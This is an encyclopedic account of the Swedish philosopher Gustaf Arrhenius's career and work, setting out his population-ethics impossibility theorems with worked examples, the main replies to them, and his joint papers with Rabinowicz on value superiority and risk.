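# Gustaf Arrhenius: career, main works and present roles

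## From Toronto and Uppsala to a chair in Stockholm

Gustaf Arrhenius (born 1966) is a Swedish moral and political philosopher. He is professor of practical philosophy, a Swedish university subject that covers ethics, political philosophy and decision theory, at Stockholm University. Since November 2014 he has also directed the Institute for Futures Studies, an interdisciplinary research institute in Stockholm. On his institute web page, *Gustaf Arrhenius*, he writes that he is best known for his research on obligations to future generations and on democratic theory. Philosophers and welfare economists know him mostly for his impossibility theorems, which are proofs that no theory for comparing populations can meet all of a certain list of requirements, each of which looks hard to deny.

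### Parfit's problem

In his talk for the Carnegie Council, *Population Ethics in the Time of Global Warming* (2015), Arrhenius pointed out that most work on how to evaluate outcomes assumes a fixed set of people and deals with how to share benefits and burdens among them. He argued that this assumption fails for future generations. What people do now affects how many people will live in the future and who they will be, as well as how well they will live. Comparing two energy policies over two centuries therefore requires comparing populations with different members and different sizes.

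Population axiology is the theory of such comparisons. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) describes its task as ordering populations by the relations "is better than" and "is as good as". The ordering concerns only goodness and leaves open whether anyone has a duty to bring about the better population.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave population ethics its modern form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His best-known case concerns total utilitarianism, the view that the better population is the one with the greater sum of welfare. Suppose a number measures how good a person's life is for them, where zero is neutral and any life above it is worth living. Ten people at level 100 have a total welfare of 1,000, while 10,001 people at level 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 1,000.1. Total utilitarianism therefore ranks the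 larger population higher.

The same holds for other numbers. If *n* people live at a high level *h*, and *e* is any level above zero, however small, then any population of more than *nh/e* people at level *e* has the greater total. In the example *nh/e* is 10,000, so 10,001 people at the lower level are enough. In Parfit's own version, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population with barely tolerable lives must be better. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

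An obvious reply is to rank populations by average welfare instead of total welfare, which puts the ten people ahead by 100 to 0.1. But Parfit pointed out that this view also ranks a world with one inhabitant above a world of billions if that person is slightly better off than the billions are on average. Few philosophers have been willing to accept that. Parfit kept looking for a theory without such consequences, which he gave the placeholder name "Theory X", but he did not find one.

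The difficulty goes deeper than the faults of two theories, because plausible judgements about populations conflict even before anyone proposes a theory. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, his Uppsala thesis, opens with a simplified version of another of Parfit's puzzles, the mere addition paradox. It compares three futures, and the numbers here are only for illustration:

- In the crowded future, 1,000 people all live at level 3.
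- In the small future, 10 people live at level 100.
- In the mixed future, the same number of people live at level 100, and there are also 990 others at level 1.

Most people judge the small future better than the crowded one. The mixed future differs from the small one only in having extra people whose lives are worth living, so it seems odd to call it worse. In the crowded future, 990 people are better off by 2 each than in the mixed one, a gain of 1,980, and the 10 at the top are worse off by 97 each, a loss of 970. Total and average welfare are both higher, everyone is equal, and the worst off have gained, so the crowded future does not seem worse than the mixed one. But if the crowded future is not worse than the mixed one, and the mixed one is not worse than the small one, then the crowded future is not worse than the small one, which contradicts the first judgement.

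At least one of these judgements has to be given up, and each choice has a drawback. Giving up the first is a large step towards the repugnant conclusion. Giving up the second means accepting that the existence of people who have lives worth living, and who take nothing from anyone, can make the world worse. Arrhenius reads Parfit as choosing this option. Giving up the third means preferring a world in which a small elite does very well and nearly everybody else does worse than they might have done, which Arrhenius calls untenable.

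In 2000 Arrhenius declined to argue that the paradox had practical relevance. He complained that philosophers who promise such relevance in their introductions often offer only "hand-waving", and said it would take a good deal of economics, political science and environmental science to show that anyone faces the choices it describes. He claimed the paradox was important to philosophy because people test a moral view against their considered beliefs about cases, and no view can pass if those beliefs contradict one another. In a short précis of his planned book *Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2017) presented much the same problem differently. He began with climate science, including the possible collapse of the Greenland ice sheet and a sea-level rise of up to seven metres, before telling readers that the findings in moral philosophy were troubling too.

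### Two doctorates

Arrhenius recalls in the acknowledgements to his Uppsala thesis that he was "quite bored" with his medical studies when he strolled past the university's philosophy department and signed up for some courses. His first teacher there was Wlodek Rabinowicz, who later supervised his master's thesis and co-wrote several papers with him.

Arrhenius was in Toronto from 1994 to 1997. He was already working on future generations by then. He and his fellow Uppsala student Krister Bykvist wrote an early report on the ethics of energy use for NUTEK, a Swedish government agency for industry and technology, and parts of it were presented to the Toronto philosophy department in May 1994 and again a year later. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng and the ethicist Peter Singer sent suggestions on the report.

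Arrhenius then earned two separate doctorates, each with its own thesis, though the theses overlap heavily. The degrees are easy to confuse, and *Gustaf Arrhenius*, the biography that the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study (SCAS) published for 2014–15, lists both in one sentence with a single year, 2000.

The Toronto thesis is *Population Axiology* (2000). Its committee consisted of Wayne Sumner, Howard Sobel and Arthur Ripstein, with Thomas Hurka as external examiner. Arrhenius thanks the three committee members together without naming a principal supervisor, though he credits Sumner with most of what he knows about theories of welfare. The Uppsala thesis, *Future Generations: A Challenge for Moral Theory*, earned him the Swedish degree of *filosofie doktor* (FD) in practical philosophy. Sven Danielsson supervised it, and Rabinowicz served as adviser.

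Only the date of Arrhenius's Toronto PhD is in doubt. The curriculum vitae on Academia Europaea's *Gustaf Arrhenius* page gives 1999 for the Toronto PhD and 2000 for the Uppsala doctorate, while the catalogue entry for *Population Axiology* gives 2000. He is missing from the University of Toronto's table of philosophy PhDs from 1990 to 1999, but this is weak evidence for the later year because the department warns that its records are incomplete. Toronto certainly came first. In the acknowledgements, which he signed in Uppsala on 17 April 2000, Arrhenius says he had already successfully defended an earlier version of part of the work at Toronto. A defence in 1999 and a formal award in 2000 would fit this evidence, but that is a guess.

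The abstracts of the two theses match almost word for word. Both end with a proof that no theory satisfies all of a set of plausible conditions. The Uppsala thesis adds a chapter that extends the argument from ranking populations to what people ought to do. Because so much of the work consists of theorems, Arrhenius had the logician Kaj Børge Hansen check them all. Parfit sent long written comments on one of Arrhenius's papers, as did the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, who had a rival theory.

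### Oxford, Stockholm and Paris

The table follows the list of posts on Academia Europaea's *Gustaf Arrhenius* page, with the Jesus College term from SCAS.

| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| April 2001 – August 2003 | Postdoctoral researcher, Faculty of Philosophy, University of Oxford |
| January 2003 – December 2006 | Research fellow, Department of Philosophy, Stockholm University |
| July 2004 – September 2011 | Senior lecturer, Stockholm University |
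| January 2006 – December 2012 | Pro Futura Scientia fellow, SCAS |
| September 2006 – September 2011 | Docent in practical philosophy, Stockholm University |
| Autumn 2006 | Visiting senior research fellow, Jesus College, Oxford |
| Spring terms from 2008 | Visiting researcher, CERSES, Paris |
| From October 2011 | Professor of practical philosophy, Stockholm University |
| From January 2012 | Fellow, Collège d'études mondiales, Paris; research fellow, Institute for Futures Studies |

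Several of these positions overlap, partly because two of them are not ordinary jobs. Docent is a Swedish academic title that universities give to people whose research and teaching go well beyond the doctorate. It usually counts towards the right to supervise doctoral students. Academia Europaea translates it as "Reader", the old British rank just below professor. Arrhenius held the title while employed as a senior lecturer.

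The Pro Futura Scientia fellowship mattered more for his research because it paid for time to do it. SCAS, an institute in Uppsala where visiting scholars can work away from their usual duties, set up the programme in 1999 with Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a large Swedish research foundation for the humanities and social sciences. Swedish universities nominate early-career researchers, and about 15 per cent of nominees are admitted, according to SCAS's *Pro Futura Scientia History and Mission*. Fellows stay connected to the university that nominated them, spend a year to eighteen months at SCAS and another year abroad, and otherwise pursue their own research questions. SCAS's *Pro Futura Scientia Fellows* lists Arrhenius among the seven people admitted in 2005, in the programme's second cohort. His fellowship lasted seven years instead of the usual five.

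Arrhenius broadened his research after the thesis, as the publication list on the Institute for Futures Studies' *Gustaf Arrhenius* page shows. In 2005 he published papers in Swedish and English on the boundary problem, the question of who should have a say in a democratic decision, along with work on whether some goods are better than any amount of others. Over the next few years he published papers on desert, on extending lives versus creating new ones, and on how to measure a voter's influence. These topics fit the main focus of his research as the SCAS biography describes it, which people should be included in different types of decisions, and how. In population axiology that means asking whose welfare to include in the comparison, and in democratic theory it means asking whose votes to count.

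He spent much of his time abroad in France. CERSES, where he spent his spring terms, was a research centre for ethics and society under CNRS, the French national research organisation. SCAS lists him there each spring from 2008 to 2011, Academia Europaea only until 2010. He also held a fellowship at the Institut d'études avancées de Paris, in spring 2010 according to SCAS. Academia Europaea gives 2010 in its list of honours but spring 2011 in its list of posts. The 2011 paper quoted above includes the institute among his affiliations, which makes the later date slightly more likely.

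Arrhenius became a professor in October 2011, in a department where Torbjörn Tännsjö already held a chair in the same subject. Arrhenius gave his inaugural lecture, on morality and future generations, at Stockholm City Hall on 28 September 2012.

### The Franco-Swedish Programme

At about the same time, he got his first experience of running something larger than a research project, the Franco-Swedish Programme in Philosophy and Economics. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, SCAS and the Fondation Maison des Sciences de l'Homme (FMSH), a Paris foundation for the social sciences, created it to get French and Swedish researchers working together. According to SCAS, a three-year pilot began in 2011, with Arrhenius and the French economist Marc Fleurbaey as its key scholars. An advisory board with one chairman from each country decided on invitations and activities. Topics included distributive justice,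 voting systems, economic democracy and duties to future generations.

Fleurbaey was a natural partner. Then a professor at Princeton, he edited the journal *Social Choice and Welfare*, as FMSH's *Marc Fleurbaey* notes, and had earlier edited *Economics and Philosophy*, where Arrhenius had published an impossibility theorem in 2000. Economists in Fleurbaey's field routinely use the method of that theorem, which is to write down conditions and prove that nothing meets them all. Much of the formal work on population ethics had come from economists, including Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson.

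FMSH's *Franco-Swedish Program in Philosophy and Economics* (2013) reports 14 seminars, 7 workshops, a conference, and 4 books and 31 papers, published or forthcoming, for the programme's first year. The programme also invited twelve senior scholars from abroad for stays of between a week and six months. The activity is impressive, but many of the 35 publications were probably under way before the programme existed, since philosophy papers commonly take more than a year to get from first draft to acceptance. The small core group consisted of the two leaders, along with the economist Stéphane Zuber and a postdoctoral philosopher, Johan Gustafsson.

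Its budget is uncertain. Arrhenius's curriculum vitae lists €900,000 for 2012 to 2014, while Fleurbaey's, from the Paris School of Economics (2025), lists €750,000 for the same years. The two men may have counted different grants. The work continued after the pilot and beyond 2014, with a *Final conference* (2015) at SCAS from 8 to 10 June 2015.

### Honours up to 2014

Arrhenius's first recorded prize was the Zetterling prize, which he received in 2003 for the best FD thesis in practical philosophy at Uppsala. The Young Academy of Sweden, a national academy for younger researchers, elected him in 2011, the year he took up his chair in Stockholm. Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars and scientists, elected him in 2013. In 2014 he was H. L. A. Hart Visiting Fellow at University College, Oxford, and became an honorary professor in the department of political science at Aarhus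 University in Denmark. He gave his inaugural lecture at Aarhus that December, on research challenges for democracy in the twenty-first century.

He was back in Uppsala as a resident fellow that autumn. On 9 September, SCAS (2014) reported his appointment as director of the Institute for Futures Studies.

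## The doctoral work on future generations and the impossibility theorems

In his Uppsala thesis, Arrhenius took up Parfit's search for "Theory X" and tested the candidates that philosophers and economists had proposed. Some add up welfare in a new way. Others redefine a life worth living, rest on doubts about the usual ways of measuring welfare, or give people different weight depending on when they live or whether they are actual or merely possible. A few change the logic of "better than". From these tests he drew up adequacy conditions, requirements that it seems any acceptable theory must meet, and proved that no theory meets them all. Unlike a list of failed theories, the proof also covers theories nobody has thought of yet.

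### The sadistic conclusion

Arrhenius (2000) followed the same plan on a smaller scale in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, examining three theories that avoid the repugnant conclusion and finding a serious fault in each. The best known of these faults is easiest to see in average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare. Start with 10 people at level 10. Adding one person at −10, whose life is worse than no life at all, lowers the average to 8.2. Adding 20 people at level 1, whose lives are worth living, lowers it to 4.0. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks adding the miserable person as better. Arrhenius gave the name "sadistic conclusion" to the claim that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones.

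More refined theories have the same problem. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a factor that grows more and more slowly with population size. For *n* people the factor is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹, where *k* is between 0 and 1. This ranks small populations roughly by their total welfare and large ones roughly by their average. Arrhenius set *k* at 0.9 and started with one person at welfare level 100. The theory then ranks adding one person at −1, which gives a value of about 94, above adding two people at +1, which gives about 92.

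Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed positive amount from each person's welfare before adding up the results. If that amount is 5, ten people at level 1 contribute −40, while one person at −10 contributes only −15. The theory can also wrongly rank a population in which everyone has negative welfare above one in which every life is worth living. A thousand people at −10 have a total value of −15,000, which is better than the −16,000 for four thousand people at level 1.

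The philosopher Theodore Sider found a formula that has a different problem. It gives full weight to the best-off person's welfare and progressively less to each person below. If each weight is half the one before, two people at level 10 have a value of 15, while one person at 14 and another at 4 have a value of 16. The formula ranks the unequal pair higher, although their total welfare is lower. For this reason, Sider did not endorse it.

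Ng's theory and critical-level utilitarianism both violate the mere addition principle, the principle that adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse. Many philosophers were willing to give up this principle to avoid the repugnant conclusion, so Arrhenius left it out of his theorem. In *Mere Addition Is Equivalent to Avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion* (2020), Nathan Franz and Dean Spears concluded that every plausible ranking of populations either satisfies the mere addition principle and avoids the sadistic conclusion, or does neither.

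A rough argument shows why. Suppose that adding certain good lives makes things worse by some amount. Adding a single life just below zero should do less damage than that, so it is the better addition, and the sadistic conclusion follows. Conversely, if adding good lives never makes things worse and adding bad lives always does, then adding the bad lives can never be better. The restriction to plausible rankings is needed because the maximin principle, which ranks populations by their worst-off member, violates mere addition without being sadistic. But it also implies that no number of excellent lives can make up for one life slightly below zero.

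### The theorem of 2000

The theorem imposes three positive conditions:

- **Dominance.** If two populations have the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
- **Addition.** If it is bad to add a group of people who are all worse off than the existing people, it is at least as bad to add a larger group who are worse off still.
- **Minimal non-extreme priority.** For some number *n*, adding *n* people with excellent lives and one person with a life slightly below zero is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with lives barely worth living.

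A theory must also avoid the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion and what Arrhenius calls the anti-egalitarian conclusion. The last is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. He assumes that a theory ranks every pair of populations and that the ranking is transitive, meaning that if population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

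The proof uses populations whose rankings form a circle. The numbers here are illustrative. Let excellent lives be at level 100 and lives barely worth living at levels 1 to 4. A theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion must imply that some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large. Suppose ten people at level 100 are enough, and minimal non-extreme priority holds when *n* is five.

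| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 1,515 people at 2 |
| B | 15 people at 100 and 1,500 at 1 |
| C | 15 people at 100 and one at −1 |
| D | 10 people at 100 and 6 at 4 |
| E | 10 people at 100 and 1,505 at 3 |

1. A is at least as good as B. They have the same size, A is perfectly equal, and its average is 2 against 1.98. Ranking B higher would be the anti-egalitarian conclusion.
2. B is at least as good as C. Both contain 15 people at 100. B adds only good lives and C adds only a bad one, so ranking C higher would be the sadistic conclusion.
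3. C is at least as good as D. Both contain ten people at 100. C adds five more excellent lives and one slightly bad life, while D adds six lives barely worth living, so minimal non-extreme priority applies.
4. D is at least as good as E, for reasons given below.
5. E is better than A. They have the same size, and everyone in E is at level 3 or higher while everyone in A is at 2, so dominance applies.

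The first four steps imply that A is at least as good as E, but the last implies that E is better than A, so no consistent theory can include both claims.

Step 4 needs its own argument. The ten people at 100 alone are at least as good as 1,515 people at 4, because ten were enough to match any such crowd. That crowd is at least as good as E, since it has the same size, perfect equality and a higher average (4 against 3.64). So the ten alone are at least as good as E. Suppose that D is worse than E. Then D is also worse than the ten alone, so adding six people at 4 to them was bad. By the addition condition, adding 1,505 people at 3 is at least as bad, so D is at least as good as E, which contradicts the supposition. If a theory requires more than ten or five people for the argument to work, a larger crowd keeps the averages in the right order.

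Each familiar theory avoids the circle by rejecting a step. Total utilitarianism rejects step 4, because enough people at level 3 outweigh ten at level 100. Average and critical-level utilitarianism reject step 2, Sider's formula rejects step 1, and maximin rejects step 3.

One way to avoid the impossibility result might be to say that some populations cannot be ranked against each other. The proof repeatedly moves from "not better than" to "at least as good as", which is only valid if every pair of populations can be ranked. Arrhenius conceded this but doubted that it would help. Someone who thinks that only welfare matters, and that one person's welfare can be compared with another's, would have to explain in terms of welfare why a small flourishing population and a huge drab one cannot be ranked. He had published a related theorem the year before in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population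 Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (1999).

Another way to escape the theorems is to bring in other values, such as liberty or desert. For example, raising everyone's welfare might make things worse if they are all criminals who do not deserve it. Arrhenius replied that the conditions can be restricted to populations that are equally good in every respect except welfare. This seems right, so the problem remains even for people who reject utilitarianism.

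### The theorem of 2011

Some philosophers, Tännsjö among them, accept the repugnant conclusion, and the 2000 theorem gives them no trouble. In 2011 Arrhenius therefore replaced the ban on it with a condition that is harder to reject. More theories meet a weak condition than a strong one, so a proof that no theory meets a set of weak conditions rules out more theories, and leaves critics with less that they can comfortably deny. The 2011 conditions are:

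- **Egalitarian dominance.** This is dominance restricted to cases where the better-off population is perfectly equal.
- **General non-extreme priority.** Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones makes up for one person being slightly worse off, whatever that person's level.
- **Non-elitism.** Lowering one person's welfare slightly is acceptable if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level.
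- **Weak non-sadism.** Some number of bad lives is such a terrible addition that adding any number of good lives would be at least as good.
- **Weak quality addition.** Some number of excellent lives is at least as good an addition as a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

Weak quality addition replaces the ban on the repugnant conclusion. It excludes what Arrhenius calls the very repugnant conclusion, in which the large population contains people in agony as well as people whose lives are barely worth living. Total utilitarianism implies this conclusion too. Ten people at welfare level 100 have a total of 1,000. A thousand people at −100 and 1,010,001 people at 0.1 have a total of 1,000.1, so the second population counts as better. A person could accept the repugnant conclusion and still reject the very repugnant one, for instance by giving suffering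 more weight than happiness.

Weak non-sadism is also weaker than a ban on the sadistic conclusion, because it allows that adding a few bad lives can be better than adding many good ones. General non-extreme priority, however, is stronger than the 2000 version, since it applies at every level of welfare and not just around zero. The new set is still more convincing as a whole.

The 2011 proof fills about thirteen pages. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016), the philosopher Teruji Thomas gave much shorter proofs of this theorem and five others, four of which go back to the thesis. The main idea is to repeat small changes until they add up to a large one. The argument starts with some excellent lives and a background group whose lives are barely worth living.

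1. Lower part of the background group to terrible lives, one slight step at a time, and raise enough of the others to excellent ones. By general non-extreme priority, the result is at least as good.
2. Replace the terrible lives with a very large crowd at levels 1 and 2. By weak non-sadism, this is at least as good again.
3. Bring everyone to level 2, lowering the excellent lives in slight steps while the people at level 1 rise. If the crowd is large enough, repeated use of non-elitism makes this at least as good.
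4. Raise everyone to level 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better.

Only barely good lives remain, and the result is better than the starting point. Adding enough barely good lives to the background group is therefore better than adding the excellent ones. Applying general non-extreme priority again adds terrible lives to the better population, which contradicts weak quality addition.

Thomas also found a mistake in the original. Arrhenius's wording of weak quality addition let the number of terrible lives depend on the population they join, but the proof needs a number fixed in advance. The repair makes the condition slightly stronger, though it is hard to imagine anyone accepting the old wording and rejecting the new one.

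The proof requires only a partial ordering of lives from worse to better, not averages or a complete ranking of populations. Arrhenius contrasts this with the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns combining individual rankings into a social one. The usual way to avoid Arrow's result is to allow comparisons between different people's welfare, but Arrhenius's theorem holds however exact those comparisons are.

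### Denying that welfare comes in small steps

The most serious reply concerns the repetition in the proof, which works only if a finite number of slight changes leads from an excellent life to a terrible one. Thomas and the philosopher Erik Carlson both pointed out that this may be false. Elliott Thornley (2021), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, explains their reply with a story by Roger Crisp. A soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster, which is mildly pleasant and can last as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life better by the same small amount, but that it never becomes as good as Haydn's.

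One can describe a life with two numbers, the first for higher goods such as autonomy or love and the second for lower goods such as pleasure. Lives are compared by their higher goods, and lower goods only break ties. Haydn's life might be (1, 0) and the oyster's (0, 1,000,000), which makes Haydn's better. Populations are compared in the same way, using the total of each kind of good.

This theory meets all five of the 2011 conditions. A slight loss is always a loss of lower goods, so an excellent life makes up for it. Terrible lives reduce the total of higher goods, and no number of barely good lives can restore it. The proof does not rule out this theory because no series of slight losses turns Haydn's life into the oyster's.

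In 2011 Arrhenius had considered a similar objection, that there might always be another welfare level between any two. He replied that the theorem could use a finite selection of levels, spaced as closely as anyone liked. This does not answer Thomas and Carlson, because infinitely many oyster lives lie between a one-day oyster life and Haydn's, and any finite selection still has a large jump somewhere.

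The weak point of the two-number theory is its account of higher goods. Autonomy, love and meaning all seem to come in degrees, and losing a tiny bit of one seems only slightly bad. Defenders answer that what matters may be whether a life is meaningful at all, or that an excellent life may need several goods together, so that losing any one of them is a large loss. Nobody knows enough about welfare to rule out either answer.

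Thornley avoids the question by introducing risk. His version of non-elitism requires only that benefits to others can make up for some tiny increase, which could be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, in one person's risk of falling from a life with autonomy to a life of mere pleasure. The original condition required that they can make up for the fall itself. But if the increase is 1/*k*, repeating the trade *k* times makes the fall certain, and transitivity then yields the original condition. Thornley revises general non-extreme priority in the same way, and the contradiction returns.

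Defenders of the two-number theory can still consistently rank outcomes that are certain. But if they rank risky options by expected value, they have to say that no amount of pleasure for any number of people could justify a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ increase in one person's risk of losing autonomy. Thornley argues that risky options are what matter in practice, since nobody ever knows exactly which population an action will produce. The small-steps reply succeeds against the theorem as Arrhenius stated it, but few people will want to accept this implication about risk.

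### Giving up transitivity, and other replies

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that "better than" is not transitive. If so, all of the judgements in a circle could be true together. Arrhenius is inclined to think that transitivity is part of what "better" means, but his reply does not depend on this. He restates the conditions as claims about what people ought to choose, and derives from them a situation in which every available action is wrong. He made the argument in *The Paradoxes of Future Generations and Normative Theory* (2004) and returned to it in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (2022), a chapter in a handbook he co-edited. The argument depends on the restated conditions, and someone might agree that one population is better than another but still deny that choosing the worse one is always wrong.

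Simon Knutsson rejects an assumption behind the theorems, that good lives can make up for other people's bad ones. On his view, a satisfactory theory need not allow such trade-offs, so conditions like general non-extreme priority lose their appeal. This is a consistent way to avoid the impossibility results, though it means that no number of wonderful lives could compensate for one slightly bad one.

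Bykvist accepts that no theory meets every condition and asks which one comes closest. In his paper in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 6*, edited by Mosquera and Torpman (2024), he counts the minimal changes needed to turn a theory's ranking into the one a condition demands. A tie where the condition demands a strict preference counts as 1, and a reversal counts as 2. He applies this to the mere addition paradox, with conditions that put the mixed future above the small one, the crowded future above the mixed one and the small future above the crowded one. Of the thirteen possible rankings, three are closest, each at a distance of 2. Each violates exactly one condition and puts a different future on top. The method rules out every theory whose ranking contains a tie, but it doesn't decide among these three. Bykvist suggests looking next at how severe and how far-fetched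 each violation is.

### What Arrhenius concludes

Arrhenius's own conclusions have become less stark. In 2011 he argued that the theorem shows that at least one considered moral belief is false and that, since justification arguably requires consistency, "we would thus seem to be forced to conclude" that no moral theory can be justified. That conclusion is hasty, because although the theorem shows that no theory fits all of these beliefs, a theory that gives up one of them might still be justified if there are good reasons for giving it up.

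By 2017, in *Précis Population Ethics*, he was calling moral nihilism "only one of many possible conclusions". In *The Problem of Optimal Population Size*, Arrhenius and Tim Campbell (2018) listed three options, none of which they thought easy: abandon a condition, become a moral sceptic, or explain away the theorems' significance. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) argued against concluding that we are helpless about climate policy because the theory is unsettled.

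Other philosophers have asked whether the theorems count against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what people think. *Impossible Ethics* quotes a suggestion by Shelly Kagan that inconsistency would be easier to accept if morality were just a tool, since the best tool might be an inconsistent one. Arrhenius was still working on what the theorems mean for justification in September 2025, when, according to the Institute for Futures Studies, he gave a talk at McGill University called "Impossibility Theorems and Moral Justification".

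The full statement of Arrhenius's views was supposed to appear in a book, *Population Ethics*, from Oxford University Press. He cited it in 2011 as a 2011 book, but it did not come out that year. By 2018 it had a longer title, *Population Ethics: The Challenge of Future Generations*, and was still forthcoming. Other philosophers have worked from the manuscript for years, and Thornley cites it as far as page 326. In 2024 Mosquera and Torpman included *Population Ethics* in a list of books "published or accepted for publication", without saying which applied or whether they meant Arrhenius's own book or the handbook.

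## Work with Rabinowicz, Bykvist and Tännsjö

While his own book stayed unpublished, Arrhenius did much of his work with other philosophers, three of them in Sweden. Wlodek Rabinowicz, his first teacher at Uppsala, became professor of practical philosophy at Lund and works on value theory and decision theory. Krister Bykvist, his fellow student at Uppsala, is professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm and writes mostly about well-being and consequentialism. Torbjörn Tännsjö, his older colleague at Stockholm, is a utilitarian who accepts the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz examined two ideas that people often use to avoid that conclusion: that some goods are better than any amount of others, and that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

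### Goods that outrank any amount of others

Someone who prefers ten excellent lives to any number of drab ones can still agree that each extra drab life makes the world a little better. They need only hold that these small improvements never add up to the value of the ten excellent lives. Parfit took this view of a single life. He thought a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an endless life of muzak and potatoes, even though every day of the endless life would be worth living.

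Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, distinguish two forms of the idea, for goods of which more is always better:

- **Strong superiority.** A single unit of one good is better than any number of units of the other.
- **Weak superiority.** Some number of units of one good is better than any number of units of the other.

The difficulty comes from series of goods, running from ecstasy to muzak, in which each good is slightly worse than the one before. The Danish philosopher Jesper Ryberg argued in 2002 that if the first good is superior to the last, then some good in between must be superior to its immediate neighbour. He found it incredible that two goods that barely differ could be related in this way, and concluded that no good is superior to another in this sense.

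In *Millian Superiorities* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz showed that Ryberg's claim about neighbours is false for strong superiority but true for weak superiority. Their counterexample has three goods whose first units are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further unit of a good adds half as much value as the one before. One unit of the best good is better than any number of units of the worst, which together are always worth less than 4 (2 + 1 + ½ + …). But no good in the series is strongly superior to its neighbour, because three units of the middle good (5.25) are worth more than one unit of the best, and three units of the worst (3.5) are worth more than one unit of the middle good.

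This works only because replacing parts of a whole with something better can make the whole worse. One unit of the middle good is worth 3 on its own and three units of the worst are worth 3.5, so exchanging the one for the three looks like an improvement. But three units of the middle good are worth 5.25 together, and exchanging each of them for three units of the worst leaves nine units worth just under 4. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that if such reversals are impossible, Ryberg is right about strong superiority too.

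Weak superiority cannot be avoided in this way. Suppose that, in a finite series of goods from G₁ to Gₙ, *m* units of G₁ are better than any number of units of Gₙ. If G₁ is strongly superior to Gₙ, *m* is one.

1. Compare G₁ with G₂. If G₁ is weakly superior to G₂, the proof is finished, because they are neighbours.
2. If it is not, then *m* units of G₁ are not better than every number of units of G₂. So some number *k* of units of G₂ is at least as good as *m* units of G₁.
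3. Since *m* units of G₁ are better than any number of units of Gₙ, transitivity implies that *k* units of G₂ are too. So G₂ is weakly superior to Gₙ.
4. Repeat the argument with the shorter series from G₂ to Gₙ. Either a suitable pair turns up on the way, or the last two goods are such a pair.

The same reasoning applies to lives. Suppose someone thinks that ten lives at level 100 are better than any number at level 1. Then somewhere on the way down, perhaps between levels 57 and 56, enough lives at one level must be better than any number at the next. Using smaller steps only makes the two levels more alike. Denying that every pair of populations can be ranked doesn't help much either, because a similar proof then shows that, for some number of lives at the higher level, no number at the lower level is better. The two-number theory discussed above includes a break of this kind at the point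 where the higher goods run out.

One response is to give up superiority and accept that enough muzak would be better than ecstasy. The other is to say that weak superiority is less dramatic than it sounds, so it can hold between goods that differ only slightly. In 2005 Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could not agree on which response was better and left the choice to the reader. Ten years later they suggested that the answer might depend on the goods. A break between two almost equally intense pleasures is hard to believe in, but it may be less strange if welfare consists of several things, such as achievement and friendship. Either way, calling the relation undramatic does not explain why no number of people at level 56 could make up for a limited number at 57, and someone who ranks populations like this has to explain that.

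In *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part I* (2008), the philosopher Jonathan Riley called the whole approach "fatally flawed" for hedonists, who think that pleasure is the only good. Riley, who has defended an infinite gap between Mill's higher and lower pleasures, argued that for hedonists, each unit of pleasure contributes as much value as any other, so a higher pleasure can outrank every amount of a lower one only if it is infinitely better. In their 2015 reply, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz pointed out an ambiguity in this argument. Ten equal units of pleasure can each account for a tenth of the total value, even if adding an eleventh raises the total by less than adding the sixth did. That answers Riley's argument as he stated it, but a hedonist would still need a reason to think that an extra hour of pleasure adds less value when it feels just as good.

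### Small gains and the risk of disaster

A second paper from 2005 used the same kind of series to defend transitivity, which Larry Temkin had been attacking for years. Temkin imagined a series of incomes that starts above a million dollars a year and falls to nothing, one dollar at a time. A large enough chance of gaining a dollar always seems to make up for a small risk of losing one, but no chance of an extra dollar seems worth any risk of losing everything. Temkin argued that these two judgements conflict, given transitivity and the principle that swapping a lottery prize for an equally good one doesn't change the lottery's value. He gave the impression that transitivity was the source of the conflict.

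In *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that Temkin's proof that a large enough chance of a gain can outweigh any risk begged the question. He had assumed that a lottery is worth its expected value, from which the conclusion follows immediately. But they found a proof that works. Suppose there are five outcomes, *a* to *e*, each slightly worse than the last. Then *b* is as good as some gamble between *a* and *c*, *c* is as good as some gamble between *b* and *d*, and *d* is as good as some gamble between *c* and *e*. Substituting these gambles into one another makes *b* as good as a gamble whose best outcome is *a* and which carries some risk of *e*. If each gamble gives a 90 per cent chance of the better prize, that risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A longer series makes the risk smaller, but never zero.

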